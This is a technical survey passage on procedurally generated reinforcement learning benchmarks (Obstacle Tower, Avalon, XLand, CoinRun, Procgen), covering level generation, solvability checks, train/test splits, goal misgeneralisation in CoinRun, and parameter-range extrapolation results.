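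The generator plans each floor before it draws any rooms. It starts with an entrance connected to an exit and applies rewriting rules that insert keys, puzzles and locked doors. It numbers each room by how many locked doors the agent must open to reach it, so the rules can put a key on the near side of its door. A second set of rules arranges the rooms on a grid, and templates then fill them with objects.

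Juliani and colleagues trained agents on 100 seeds and two visual themes. They then tested the agents on new seeds, both with the familiar themes and with a third theme. Fifteen volunteers also played after five minutes of practice. The table gives the average number of floors completed.

| Player | New seeds | New seeds and a new theme |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, an improved version of DQN | 3.4 | 0.8 |
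| People | 15.6 | 9.3 |

Rainbow handled some new layouts but failed almost completely when the theme changed too. A test with new seeds alone would have missed this failure. The evidence is thin because there were only five test seeds. A theme also changes both the textures and the shapes of objects, so the result does not show which caused the failure. Separate parameters for texture and shape would have made it possible to tell.

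*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) is a 3D survival game in which researchers can control features such as cliff height, the number of predators, and the size and colour of objects. The standard benchmark mainly varies the terrain and leaves most other variation switched off. Even so, agents scored no better than random play when they trained on worlds of every difficulty from the start. They learned only when the difficulty rose gradually. A designer can likewise build many parameters early and switch them on as agents improve.

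### Composing goals and rules: XLand

The systems described so far vary a task's setting more than its purpose. XLand, a 3D environment from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), also composes new goals. Its building blocks are statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the yellow cube is near my opponent". A goal consists of one or more options, and an option is a set of statements that must all be true. For example, an agent might earn a reward whenever

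(it holds a purple sphere and is near a yellow sphere) or (it sees its opponent).

Adding a statement to the list is like adding a parameter, and allowing more or longer options is like widening a range. A full task combines a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of any other players.

The generator builds a world by picking a grid size and placing floor pieces and ramps one at a time. After each placement, it updates which pieces may go in the remaining squares so that neighbouring pieces fit together. The largest connected area becomes the playable region, and objects appear only there. A further step can adjust the world to a particular game so that every object and floor the game refers to is present and exposed.

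The number of goals grows very fast, but many differently written goals are the same. "See the sphere or do not see the sphere" is always satisfied, so it is the same goal as "See the cube or do not see the cube". With 200 statements and three options of three statements each, there are 200⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁰, ways to write a goal. The paper bounds the number of different goals between roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁸. On average, each distinct goal can therefore be written in hundreds of ways or more, and a designer who counted them all as different goals would greatly overstate the benchmark's variety.

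XLand measures the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which one gives a reward and the other does not. For example, the goals "hold the sphere" and "hold the sphere near the cube" depend on whether the agent holds the sphere and whether the sphere is near the cube, which makes four possible situations. The goals differ only when the agent holds the sphere away from the cube, so their distance is 1/4. A related measure is the share of situations in which nobody earns a reward. If a goal is satisfied in every situation or in none, all policies score the same on it, so it is useless as a test.

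*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extended XLand with production rules, which change the objects during play. In one task, bringing the wrong pair of objects together makes them disappear. Neither version was publicly released. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) made *XLand-MiniGrid*, an open-source alternative that moves the idea to a simple grid and comes with millions of ready-made tasks.

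### Newer platforms and machine-made environments

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) adds explicit parameters to many existing simulators through one interface. The platform tests world models, which are learned programs that predict how a scene will change after each action. Each parameter has a name, such as physics.floor.friction, and the experimenter can fix it or sample it at the start of an episode, after which it stays constant until the episode ends. Atari games do not give access to their inner workings, so the platform instead alters the image the agent receives, for example by blurring it or covering part of it. This adds visual parameters to almost any game but does not change the physics.

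In one experiment, an agent had to push a T-shaped block to a target. A world model called LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of attempts under normal conditions, 22% when the block's colour changed and only 6% when the background colour changed. Another, DINO-WM, succeeded in 20% under normal conditions and 18% when the agent's colour changed, but only 4% when the agent's size changed. A single score from randomly mixed conditions would have hidden the models' different weaknesses.

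Language models can now write the code for whole environments. A designer can check this code as they would a person's, by confirming that the same seed always produces the same level and that each parameter changes only what it should. A solver, a program that searches for a winning route, can show that a level can be won. But if one language model writes both the generator and the solver, the two may share a mistake, such as treating locked doors as open. To catch this, the designer can replay the solver's actions in the finished environment and check that they earn the reward.

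A successful replay shows that a solution exists, but it does not rule out an unintended shortcut. Albrecht and colleagues saw agents open doors in Avalon by jumping while holding the latch, without learning to lift it. Unity fixed bugs in Obstacle Tower that only learning agents had found. It is therefore worth training an agent on a new generator and watching how it earns its reward before publishing scores.

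Some learned world models can generate playable scenes without a hand-written simulator. These scenes are much harder to check, because there may be no map for a solver to search and no friction value to set. Maes and colleagues found that the size of a model's prediction errors was a poor guide to whether plans made with it would succeed. They also cite evidence that a model can reproduce observed motion accurately without learning the physical law behind it. Their models were built for planning, so this is only indirect evidence about generated environments, but it suggests that predictions are least reliable outside the training conditions, which is where a designer wants to extend the parameter ranges. If an agent fails there, the cause could be the agent or the generated world. For now, such environments seem better suited to varied training than to measuring generalisation.

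### A maze generator, step by step

In a small example of a hybrid generator, the agent has to reach the exit of a maze, and the designer has chosen five parameters.

| Parameter | Meaning | Training range | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| size | Squares along each side | 9, 11, 13 or 15 | 11 |
| walls | Share of squares that are walls | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| keys | Number of keys, each opening one locked door | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 |
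| slip | Chance that the agent slips and stays where it is | 0 to 0.2 | 0 |
| light | Brightness of the image | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |

The seed determines everything else, including the positions of the walls, keys, doors, start and exit. In outline, the program is:

```
make_level(ranges, seed):
    for each parameter:
        value = sample from its range, using random(seed, parameter name)
    for attempt = 1 to 1000:
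        maze  = build(values, random(seed, "layout", attempt))
        route = solve(maze)
        if a route exists:
            save seed, values, attempt and route
            return the maze, drawn at the chosen brightness
    report that these values produced no solvable maze
```

Here random(seed, name) starts a separate stream of random numbers for each purpose. Changing the brightness therefore leaves the walls where they were, so the experimenter can test an agent in the same maze in good and poor light and attribute any difference in its average score to the light.

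The solver must track the agent's position and which keys the agent holds. A 15 × 15 maze with two keys has at most 225 × 4 = 900 combinations, so a breadth-first search quickly finds the shortest route. This search explores all routes of one step, then all routes of two steps, and so on.

When moves can slip, even the best possible policy may often fail a maze that has a route to the goal, because it runs out of time. Suppose the shortest route has 80 steps, each move has a 0.2 chance of slipping and the time limit is 100 steps. The best policy needs at least 80 successful moves out of 100, and it would get them only 56% of the time. With a limit of 120 steps, it would succeed more than 99% of the time. The generator should therefore set the time limit based on the length of the route and the chance of slipping.

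Brightness needs a different check, because the solver reads the map rather than the image and would find a route even if the walls were invisible. If walls have a grey value of 40 and floors 60, on a scale from 0 to 255, a brightness of 0.5 changes these to 20 and 30, which are easy to tell apart. At 0.02 they become 0.8 and 1.2, which both round to 1, so the walls look the same as the floors.

Now suppose the designer adds a sixth parameter, the number of guards who patrol the maze, with a default of 0 so that older configurations still work. The guards also need their own stream of random numbers. If the whole program shared one stream, a new draw for the guards could shift every later number and make seed 42 produce a different maze, even with no guards in it. To check that old levels haven't changed, the designer rebuilds a large sample of them, compares the maps and images with stored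 copies, and replays the saved routes.

The new parameter must also leave the observation format and the list of actions unchanged, or policies trained on the old version will no longer run. The solver needs an update too, because a route that is open now may be blocked a moment later. If the guards repeat an eight-step patrol, the search also has to track which step they are on, and this raises the maximum number of combinations from 900 to 7,200.

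### Unsolvable levels and biased rejection

Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but they do not guarantee it. A few impossible levels hardly affect an overall average, but they can distort comparisons between regions of the parameter space. If 1% of all levels are impossible, and all of them lie in a corner that contains 2% of the levels, then half of that corner is impossible, and even a perfect policy would appear to generalise badly there.

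A level may be possible even if players repeatedly fail it. Albrecht and colleagues had 32 people play Avalon's 1,000 test worlds, with at least five players per world. They replaced every world that players reported as practically impossible, but on investigation only one was.

Filtering levels by an agent's success is also risky. In one XLand experiment, a new world entered the training set only if the agent earned a reward in at least one but fewer than half of 100 episodes. This kept training challenging, but the same rule would make a poor test set because it would select levels to suit one agent's abilities.

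Discarding unsolvable mazes can bias the benchmark even when the solver is correct. Suppose half the mazes should have sparse walls and half dense ones, and that 95% of the sparse mazes are solvable but only 25% of the dense ones. If the program discards each unsolvable maze and redraws all the parameters, including wall density, dense mazes will make up 0.25 / (0.95 + 0.25), or about 21%, of the result, even though the configuration file still specifies an even split. Extra keys also make a maze more likely to be unsolvable, so mazes with both dense walls and many keys become especially rare, and parameters that the designer meant to be independent become correlated.

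The maze program avoids this by keeping the parameter values and redrawing only the layout, but a subtler bias remains. In a dense maze, a route is more likely to exist if the start and exit are close together, so the solvable ones tend to have short routes. An agent could then seem to cope well with dense walls because its routes were shorter. Recording each route's length reveals this bias, and making route length a parameter would remove it.

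Designing rules that always produce solvable levels, as Obstacle Tower aims to do, reduces the need to reject levels but can introduce other distortions. For example, XLand keeps the largest connected area, so a large grid can contain a small playable region. The generator should therefore record both the size requested and the size produced.

### Near-identical levels

A generator can accept billions of seeds and still produce few different levels. For example, one that combines ten room layouts, 25 key positions and four colour schemes can make only 1,000 different levels. If an agent trains on 500 random seeds and all levels are equally likely, the chance that a new seed produces a level it has already seen is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A researcher who assumes that new seeds always produce new levels would miss this overlap between the training and test sets.

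Exact copies are easy to find by comparing the finished levels instead of their seeds. The comparison should usually treat rotations and mirror images as the same layout, as the XLand paper did when it counted worlds. The paper estimated that a grid of 9 × 9 pieces allows more than 10¹⁶ different layouts in which the ramps connect properly and at least half the area is accessible.

Detecting near copies requires a measure of what matters for the task. For navigation, the XLand paper calculated the shortest route between every pair of squares and compared the distributions of route lengths. Two mazes can have almost the same distribution even if many squares differ, while changing one wall can turn a short walk into a long one. A cruder test is to replay the saved route from one maze in many others. If the route often reaches the exit, the mazes are too similar to show much about generalisation.

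### Slow simulation

Every new parameter adds conditions to compare, so simulator speed limits how many parameters a researcher can study. Juliani and colleagues measured Obstacle Tower at about 101 steps per second on its lowest floor and 70 on floor 20. *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020) reports 43 steps per second for the 100-floor version. Avalon runs at about 7,000 steps per second, and XLand-MiniGrid reached millions during training.

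A study with ten settings, five repetitions of each, and 20 million steps per run, as in the Obstacle Tower experiments, would take a billion steps in total. One copy of the simulator would need about 165 days at 70 steps per second, 40 hours at 7,000, and 17 minutes at a million. Running many copies at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computing.

Simulation speed can also vary with the parameters, as it did between the floors of Obstacle Tower. If researchers train agents for the same number of hours in each condition, those in complex environments will complete fewer steps, which will partly explain their lower scores. Giving each condition the same number of steps is fairer.

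Part of the compute goes to generating and checking the levels. The 2023 version of XLand addressed this by sampling a large pool of tasks in advance instead of creating each one during training. The designer then runs the solver once, and all users of the benchmark can work with the same checked levels.

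## Splitting training from test levels: CoinRun and Procgen

The simplest way to split a generator's levels between training and testing is to split the seeds. Researchers at OpenAI built CoinRun around this split in 2018 and extended it to the 16 games of Procgen a year later. Their experiments measured how many training levels an agent needs to handle new ones. Other researchers then moved a single object in CoinRun and found a fault that ordinary test levels would not have exposed, however many were used.

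### The game and its levels

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, pits and moving enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. The episode ends when the character hits an obstacle or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward, so an agent's average score corresponds to the share of levels it completes. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the game is deliberately simple, so that existing algorithms can learn to play it almost perfectly with enough levels and training.

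A seed completely determines each level. The generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. These features change together, so researchers cannot use the difficulty setting to study any one of them alone.

### Scores against the number of training levels

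The researchers trained agents on nine sets of levels. Eight sets contained between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth was unbounded, with a new random seed for every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers averaged its score over 10,000 episodes, separately for its training levels and for new ones. They repeated the experiment five times with freshly generated training sets, so the results did not depend on a single selection of levels.

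Training was equally long for every agent, so agents with fewer levels replayed each one more often. An agent training on the unbounded set played about 2 million levels. If episodes were about as long in the other conditions, agents played each level about 20,000 times in the smallest set and about 125 times in the set of 16,000.

The experiment also compared a small three-layer neural network for processing the images, from earlier work on Atari games, with a deeper one from a training system called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels completed for six of the nine sets.

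| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The generalisation gap is the difference between training and test scores. It is wide with few training levels, which the agent can memorise, and shrinks as more levels raise the test score. For the IMPALA network, the gap falls from 33 percentage points with 100 levels to 19 with 500 and 2 with 4,000. The scores themselves also matter. With the most training levels, both networks have almost no gap, but the small one completes only about 90% of levels.

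The number of training levels also affects how the networks compare. With 100 training levels, the two are indistinguishable on new levels, but with 500 the IMPALA network leads by ten points. A benchmark with only 100 training levels would not have shown the deeper network's advantage.

A test score of 67% is less impressive than it sounds, because a policy that could not see the screen completed about half of the hard levels in the slightly different version of CoinRun that became part of Procgen. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method used to produce the curve applies to any generator.

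Instead of using fixed training sets, a researcher could compare how quickly agents learn when every level is new. The CoinRun paper calls this a reasonable substitute but prefers fixed sets, because well-chosen training settings can speed up learning without helping an agent generalise better from a limited number of levels.

### Two harder games

The same researchers drew the curve for two more games, using the IMPALA network with an added memory. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9 × 9 squares around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92.1% of those mazes and 68.1% of new ones. With 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2% and 87.5%, and the gap closed only near 128,000, when it solved 99.1% of both. In CoinRun, the gap had nearly closed at 4,000 levels. The researchers suggest that having to remember what it has seen makes it harder for an agent to generalise. However, the CoinRun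 agents had no memory, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the game from that of the network.

In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across larger levels, and the agent has to explore and sometimes backtrack. Each coin is worth one point, and collecting them all earns a bonus of nine. Agents were trained for 2 billion steps.

| Training levels | Average points, training | Average points, test |
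|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Here the training score first falls and then rises as the number of training levels grows. In supervised learning it usually just falls, because more examples are harder to fit. But a reinforcement learning agent has to reach a reward before it can learn from it. The researchers think that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, a series of tasks from easy to hard. Some levels are easy enough to solve early, and the skills learned there help with the others. The score probably dips in the middle because there are too many levels to memorise but too few to teach general skills.

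An experiment on Procgen supports this explanation. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a single difficult level in each of eight games. After 200 million steps, the agents averaged a score of zero in all eight, although the same algorithm makes progress in these games when the levels vary. A higher training score on a larger set of levels can therefore reflect better generalisation rather than more memorising.

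### Regularisation and randomness

With the number of levels fixed at 500, the CoinRun researchers tested whether changes to training could improve the score on new levels. They tried four standard methods of regularisation, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely:

- a penalty on large weights in the network, called L2 regularisation
- dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step
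- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network
- data augmentation, here done by covering random rectangles of the image with random colours.

All four methods raised the test score, though dropout raised it less than the L2 penalty did. Combining the three methods other than dropout was only slightly better than using the best one alone, perhaps because they correct similar weaknesses.

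Adding randomness helped more than any of these methods. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or changed the training objective to reward more varied actions, and both changes helped by a similar amount. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because these agents trained for 512 million steps and those with the L2 penalty for 256 million. The researchers expected the benefit to vary widely between environments and to be smaller where the environment is already random. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues that randomness does not reliably prevent overfitting.

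### Procgen

Procgen applies the same split to 16 games, including CoinRun, mazes, a shooting game and a game in which fish eat smaller fish. In the standard generalisation test, agents train on 500 levels per game in hard mode or 200 in easy mode, and are tested on levels from the full distribution. Training takes 200 million steps per game in hard mode, or about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and 25 million steps in easy mode, or about three hours.

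Cobbe and colleagues first measured training and test performance in every game, using from 100 to 100,000 training levels. In almost all games, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The researchers chose 500 levels for regular use because repeating the full set of measurements would take too much computation, and because generalisation begins to appear at around that number. They deliberately left a large gap so that better methods would have room to show an improvement. In some games, however, the gap at 500 levels is small only because agents do badly on both training and test levels.

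Another experiment imitated the way researchers usually train agents on Atari games. Every episode took the agent through the same sequence of levels until it failed one. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, scores collapsed because the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

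The generalisation gap also depends on how often an agent plays each training level. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, tested a method that returns more often to the levels from which the agent seems likely to learn most. In easy mode, it significantly reduced the gap in 7 of the 16 games, and in 10 when combined with a form of data augmentation. Two studies with the same number of training levels can therefore have different gaps if they sample the levels differently.

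### The 2020 competition

The organisers of a 2020 Procgen competition wrote four new games that participants never saw, to stop them from tuning their methods to familiar ones. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes how teams submitted their training code and the organisers ran it on the 16 public games and the four hidden ones. They trained each agent on 200 levels for 8 million steps and tested it on 1,000 randomly sampled levels.

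The scores were scaled so that 0 roughly matches a policy that cannot see the screen and 1 is close to the best possible. The winning team scored 0.61, against 0.20 for the organisers' PPO baseline. In a second track with unlimited training levels, the same team scored 0.77 and the baseline 0.37. Each figure is the best of three trials, which slightly inflates all the scores.

The two tracks ranked the teams differently. The team that came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200, and the team that came second with 200 levels came seventh with unlimited ones. This supports the CoinRun researchers' decision to test with fixed sets of levels. Every policy was trained on the same game it was tested on, so the hidden games tested whether a training method works on a new game, not whether a trained policy does.

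### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the easy-mode split, but in different ways that make their scores hard to compare. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows what it calls the standard protocol, training on levels 0 to 199 and testing on levels from 200 onwards. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same training levels but tests on the full easy distribution. The overlap hardly matters, since the 200 training levels are a tiny fraction of that distribution. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a world model on a million recorded steps from 200 levels, so its agents start from data that other agents have to collect themselves.

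*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also uses 200 levels per game, half of them easy and half hard, but evaluates its agents on those same levels. That suits a study of how well agents learn, but the scores do not measure generalisation.

How the tester picks actions can matter even more. A policy usually gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample actions according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one. Keshari tried both methods on the same policies after a short training run of 8 million steps. In the game miner, the policies averaged 5.93 points on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action. Purely random play scored 1.17, so the policies looked well above chance with sampling and below it with the other method. In fruitbot, taking the most likely action gave the higher score.

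Keshari also examined the published code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested on new levels. All 11 sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, and nine of them did not state this choice in the test code. Six reported a running average collected during training rather than the score of the finished policy. A ranking based on recent papers would therefore mix scores from several tests.

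### Moving the coin

In all the CoinRun experiments described so far, the coin lay at the far right of every training and test level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels, then tested them on levels where the coin lay at a random reachable spot.

The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally passing the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the goal it was rewarded for. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

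The researchers then tested whether the agents had learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been, or simply to move right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right.

PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which predicts future rewards and guides the policy's learning. Its predictions were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

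The researchers found the same kind of fault in other Procgen games:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with symbols | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem in 89% of cases |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys it did not need |

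Unlike the other cases, the maze with symbols has no obviously correct answer. Training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the test reveals the agent's preference rather than a clear error.

### Why the ordinary test missed it

CoinRun's usual training and test levels come from the same generator, which varies the layout, obstacles and artwork but always puts the coin at the right-hand end. Collecting the coin and going to the end therefore earn the same reward in every level. A policy that has learned the wrong goal, going to the end, can score perfectly on both sets, with a generalisation gap of zero. More levels would not help, because the coin's position, an important parameter, would still have only one value.

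Even with the coin moved, an agent heading for the end of the level will sometimes run into it by accident, so its score should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%. The researchers think the agent's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at avoiding enemies and pits.

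In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made a similar check by making the coin invisible. Their agent's score hardly changed, so it had probably been hitting the coin by chance. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have. The coin may therefore have weakly influenced some agents, but clearly not enough to guide them.

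### How much variation is enough

Two experiments on CoinRun suggest that a little variation in the coin's position during training can teach agents to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and the agents went for it far more reliably in the test. Randomising more of the levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the position in every level, but over a narrow range. When the coin could lie at any of three positions in the last 20% of the level, spaced 10% apart, the agents learned to collect it wherever it was.

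Other environments need more variation in training. In the maze with the cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a growing region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used three small maze games to measure what share of training levels must be "distinguishing" for agents to learn the right goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent that follows the wrong goal can do badly there, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner. They varied the share from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary random sampling, agents learned the right goal at about 1% in one game, but only at about 10% in the other two.

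Rare levels have little effect because they contribute little to the average return. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that follows the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α = 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can end with either goal, and the average training score will barely differ between the two.

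A designer can look for the fault by examining the distinguishing levels separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 mazes that had the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. They mapped the agent's score for each position, which showed where it found the cheese and where it didn't. This requires a generator that can change the cheese's position alone.

The researchers also tested training methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent's return is far below the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so these methods select such levels more often. In the game with the cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of these methods learned the right goal at a share of 1%, where random sampling failed. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every nonzero share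 tested, but it needed the exact best return for each level, which is rarely available. With estimated returns, one of the methods did worse than random sampling in the game with keys and chests.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after the original training. Their method used images from 50 unrewarded levels with moved coins to produce two possible goals, and a person then chose one. After further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. This was not a zero-shot test, because the agent had already trained on the new kind of level before the evaluation. The algorithm is also proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

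### Varied levels and readable networks

The number of training levels also seems to affect what a network represents. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined agents trained on the original CoinRun for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to something recognisable, such as a saw or a coin. They trained two models for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of eight features in each model made sense. The table shows the averages.

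| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The model trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level, using irrelevant objects in the background. Models that generalised well had features for the objects in the game. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to arise where the training levels are varied enough. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features responded to objects.

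The evidence is suggestive at best. The judgements were subjective, and ranged from 4% to 53% for the models trained on 100 levels. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a model had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

They had stronger evidence that the features in their main model, trained on unlimited levels, affected its behaviour. When they edited the network to weaken its response to saws, the share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.4% to 12.8%, while losses to enemies hardly changed.

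An interpretable feature still does not guarantee that the policy has learned the right goal. The main model had a feature for coins, and a coin-like shape beside a wall briefly raised its predicted chance of success from 95% to 98%. But the coin was always at the end of the level in this training too, so although the network could recognise a coin, the feature does not show whether the policy would turn back for one in the middle of a level.

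### Choosing the number of training levels

The designer of a new benchmark can start with a small version of the CoinRun experiment. The training sets might contain 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 levels, plus an unbounded set, with several freshly generated sets of each size. At least two networks are worth testing, because the gap between training and test performance closed at very different numbers of training levels for the two in CoinRun. The best number of training levels then depends on the benchmark's purpose.

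| Purpose | Suitable number of training levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing training methods | Enough to beat a policy that can't see, but few enough to leave a clear gap | 500 levels in Procgen's hard mode |
| Testing the effect of changing one parameter | Enough to almost close the ordinary gap | 100,000 levels in the moved-coin test |
| Estimating performance in use | As many varied levels as the agent has time to learn from | Unbounded set |

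When a test changes a single parameter, the ordinary gap between training and test performance should be small, so that it isn't confused with the effect of that parameter. If an agent trained on 100 levels had missed the moved coin, it might have failed because the layout was new. The agents trained on 100,000 levels could handle new layouts, so the coin's position was the likely cause of their failure.

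The test set needs enough levels too. If an agent completes a share p of new levels, the standard error of its score on n independent levels is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80%, that is 4 percentage points with 100 test levels, 1.3 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 10,000. With 100 levels, a three-point difference between two methods would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Testing takes little compute compared with training, so there is little reason to use few levels. More test levels do not remove the variation between training runs, however. With 500 training levels, the IMPALA network's test score in CoinRun had a standard deviation of about one point across the five repetitions.

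Before fixing the number, the designer should list everything that stays the same in all levels and could help an agent predict the reward. In CoinRun, that list would have included the coin's position. The designer should then either vary each item in training or add a separate test in which it changes.

Rare variations also limit how small the training set can be. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, 2% of levels, or about 2,000, had a randomly placed coin. In a 200-level set, 2% is only four levels on average, and about one such set in 57 would have none. The experiment does not show that four levels would be enough, so a designer with a small training set should choose the number of these levels directly and check that the agent learns from them.

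## Widening the range of each parameter

Adding levels to CoinRun did not change the generator's parameter ranges. To measure how far beyond its training conditions a policy still works, a designer has to choose the ranges for both training and testing. The main difficulty is that a wider range often contains harder environments as well as less familiar ones, so a lower score could come from either.

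### Fixed, random and extreme versions

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) gives each of six control tasks two or three adjustable physical parameters. In the four simpler tasks, the agent balances a pole on a cart (CartPole), drives a car up a hill (MountainCar), swings up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) or holds a pendulum upright (Pendulum). In the other two, it controls a simulated walking robot with two legs (HalfCheetah) or one (Hopper).

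Each task comes in three versions. The deterministic version, D, keeps every parameter at its usual value. The random version, R, draws each parameter from an interval around that value at the start of every episode. The extreme version, E, draws each parameter from two intervals, one below R's and one above it. The values for Pendulum are as follows.

| Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75, or 1.25 to 1.5 |
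| Mass | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75, or 1.25 to 1.5 |

The researchers chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. They measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres, instead of the return. Returns are harder to compare across settings because a heavier robot uses more energy and so earns a different reward for the same walk.

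They trained agents on each version and tested them on all three, which gives nine combinations. If RE stands for the success rate after training on R and testing on E, their three summary scores are

Default = DD, Interpolation = RR, Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

The extrapolation score is a geometric mean of three parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. Two of the three parts come from agents trained in a single environment, so the score depends heavily on how those agents perform.

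### Results for standard and specialised methods

Packer and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, with two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt aims to make the policy robust by learning from every episode for the first two thirds of training and then only from the 10% of episodes with the lowest rewards. RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts for two episodes in the same environment, so that the policy can adapt to it. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks. The policies in the first four rows had no memory.

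| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the standard algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised ones. EPOpt improved on plain PPO, but it mostly failed to learn when combined with A2C.

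These averages mix failure to learn with failure to generalise. PPO never succeeded in the fixed version of Pendulum, whereas EPOpt with PPO always did. Without Pendulum, the extrapolation averages are 58.0 for PPO and 60.2 for EPOpt with PPO, so EPOpt's lead shrinks from 11 points to 2. The results for single tasks are easier to interpret, and they show that the same kind of widening can lower scores sharply in one task and only slightly in another. In Hopper, PPO fell from 85.5 on Default to 39.7 on Interpolation and 10.4 on Extrapolation. In CartPole, A2C scored 100, 100 and 93.6 on the same three tests.

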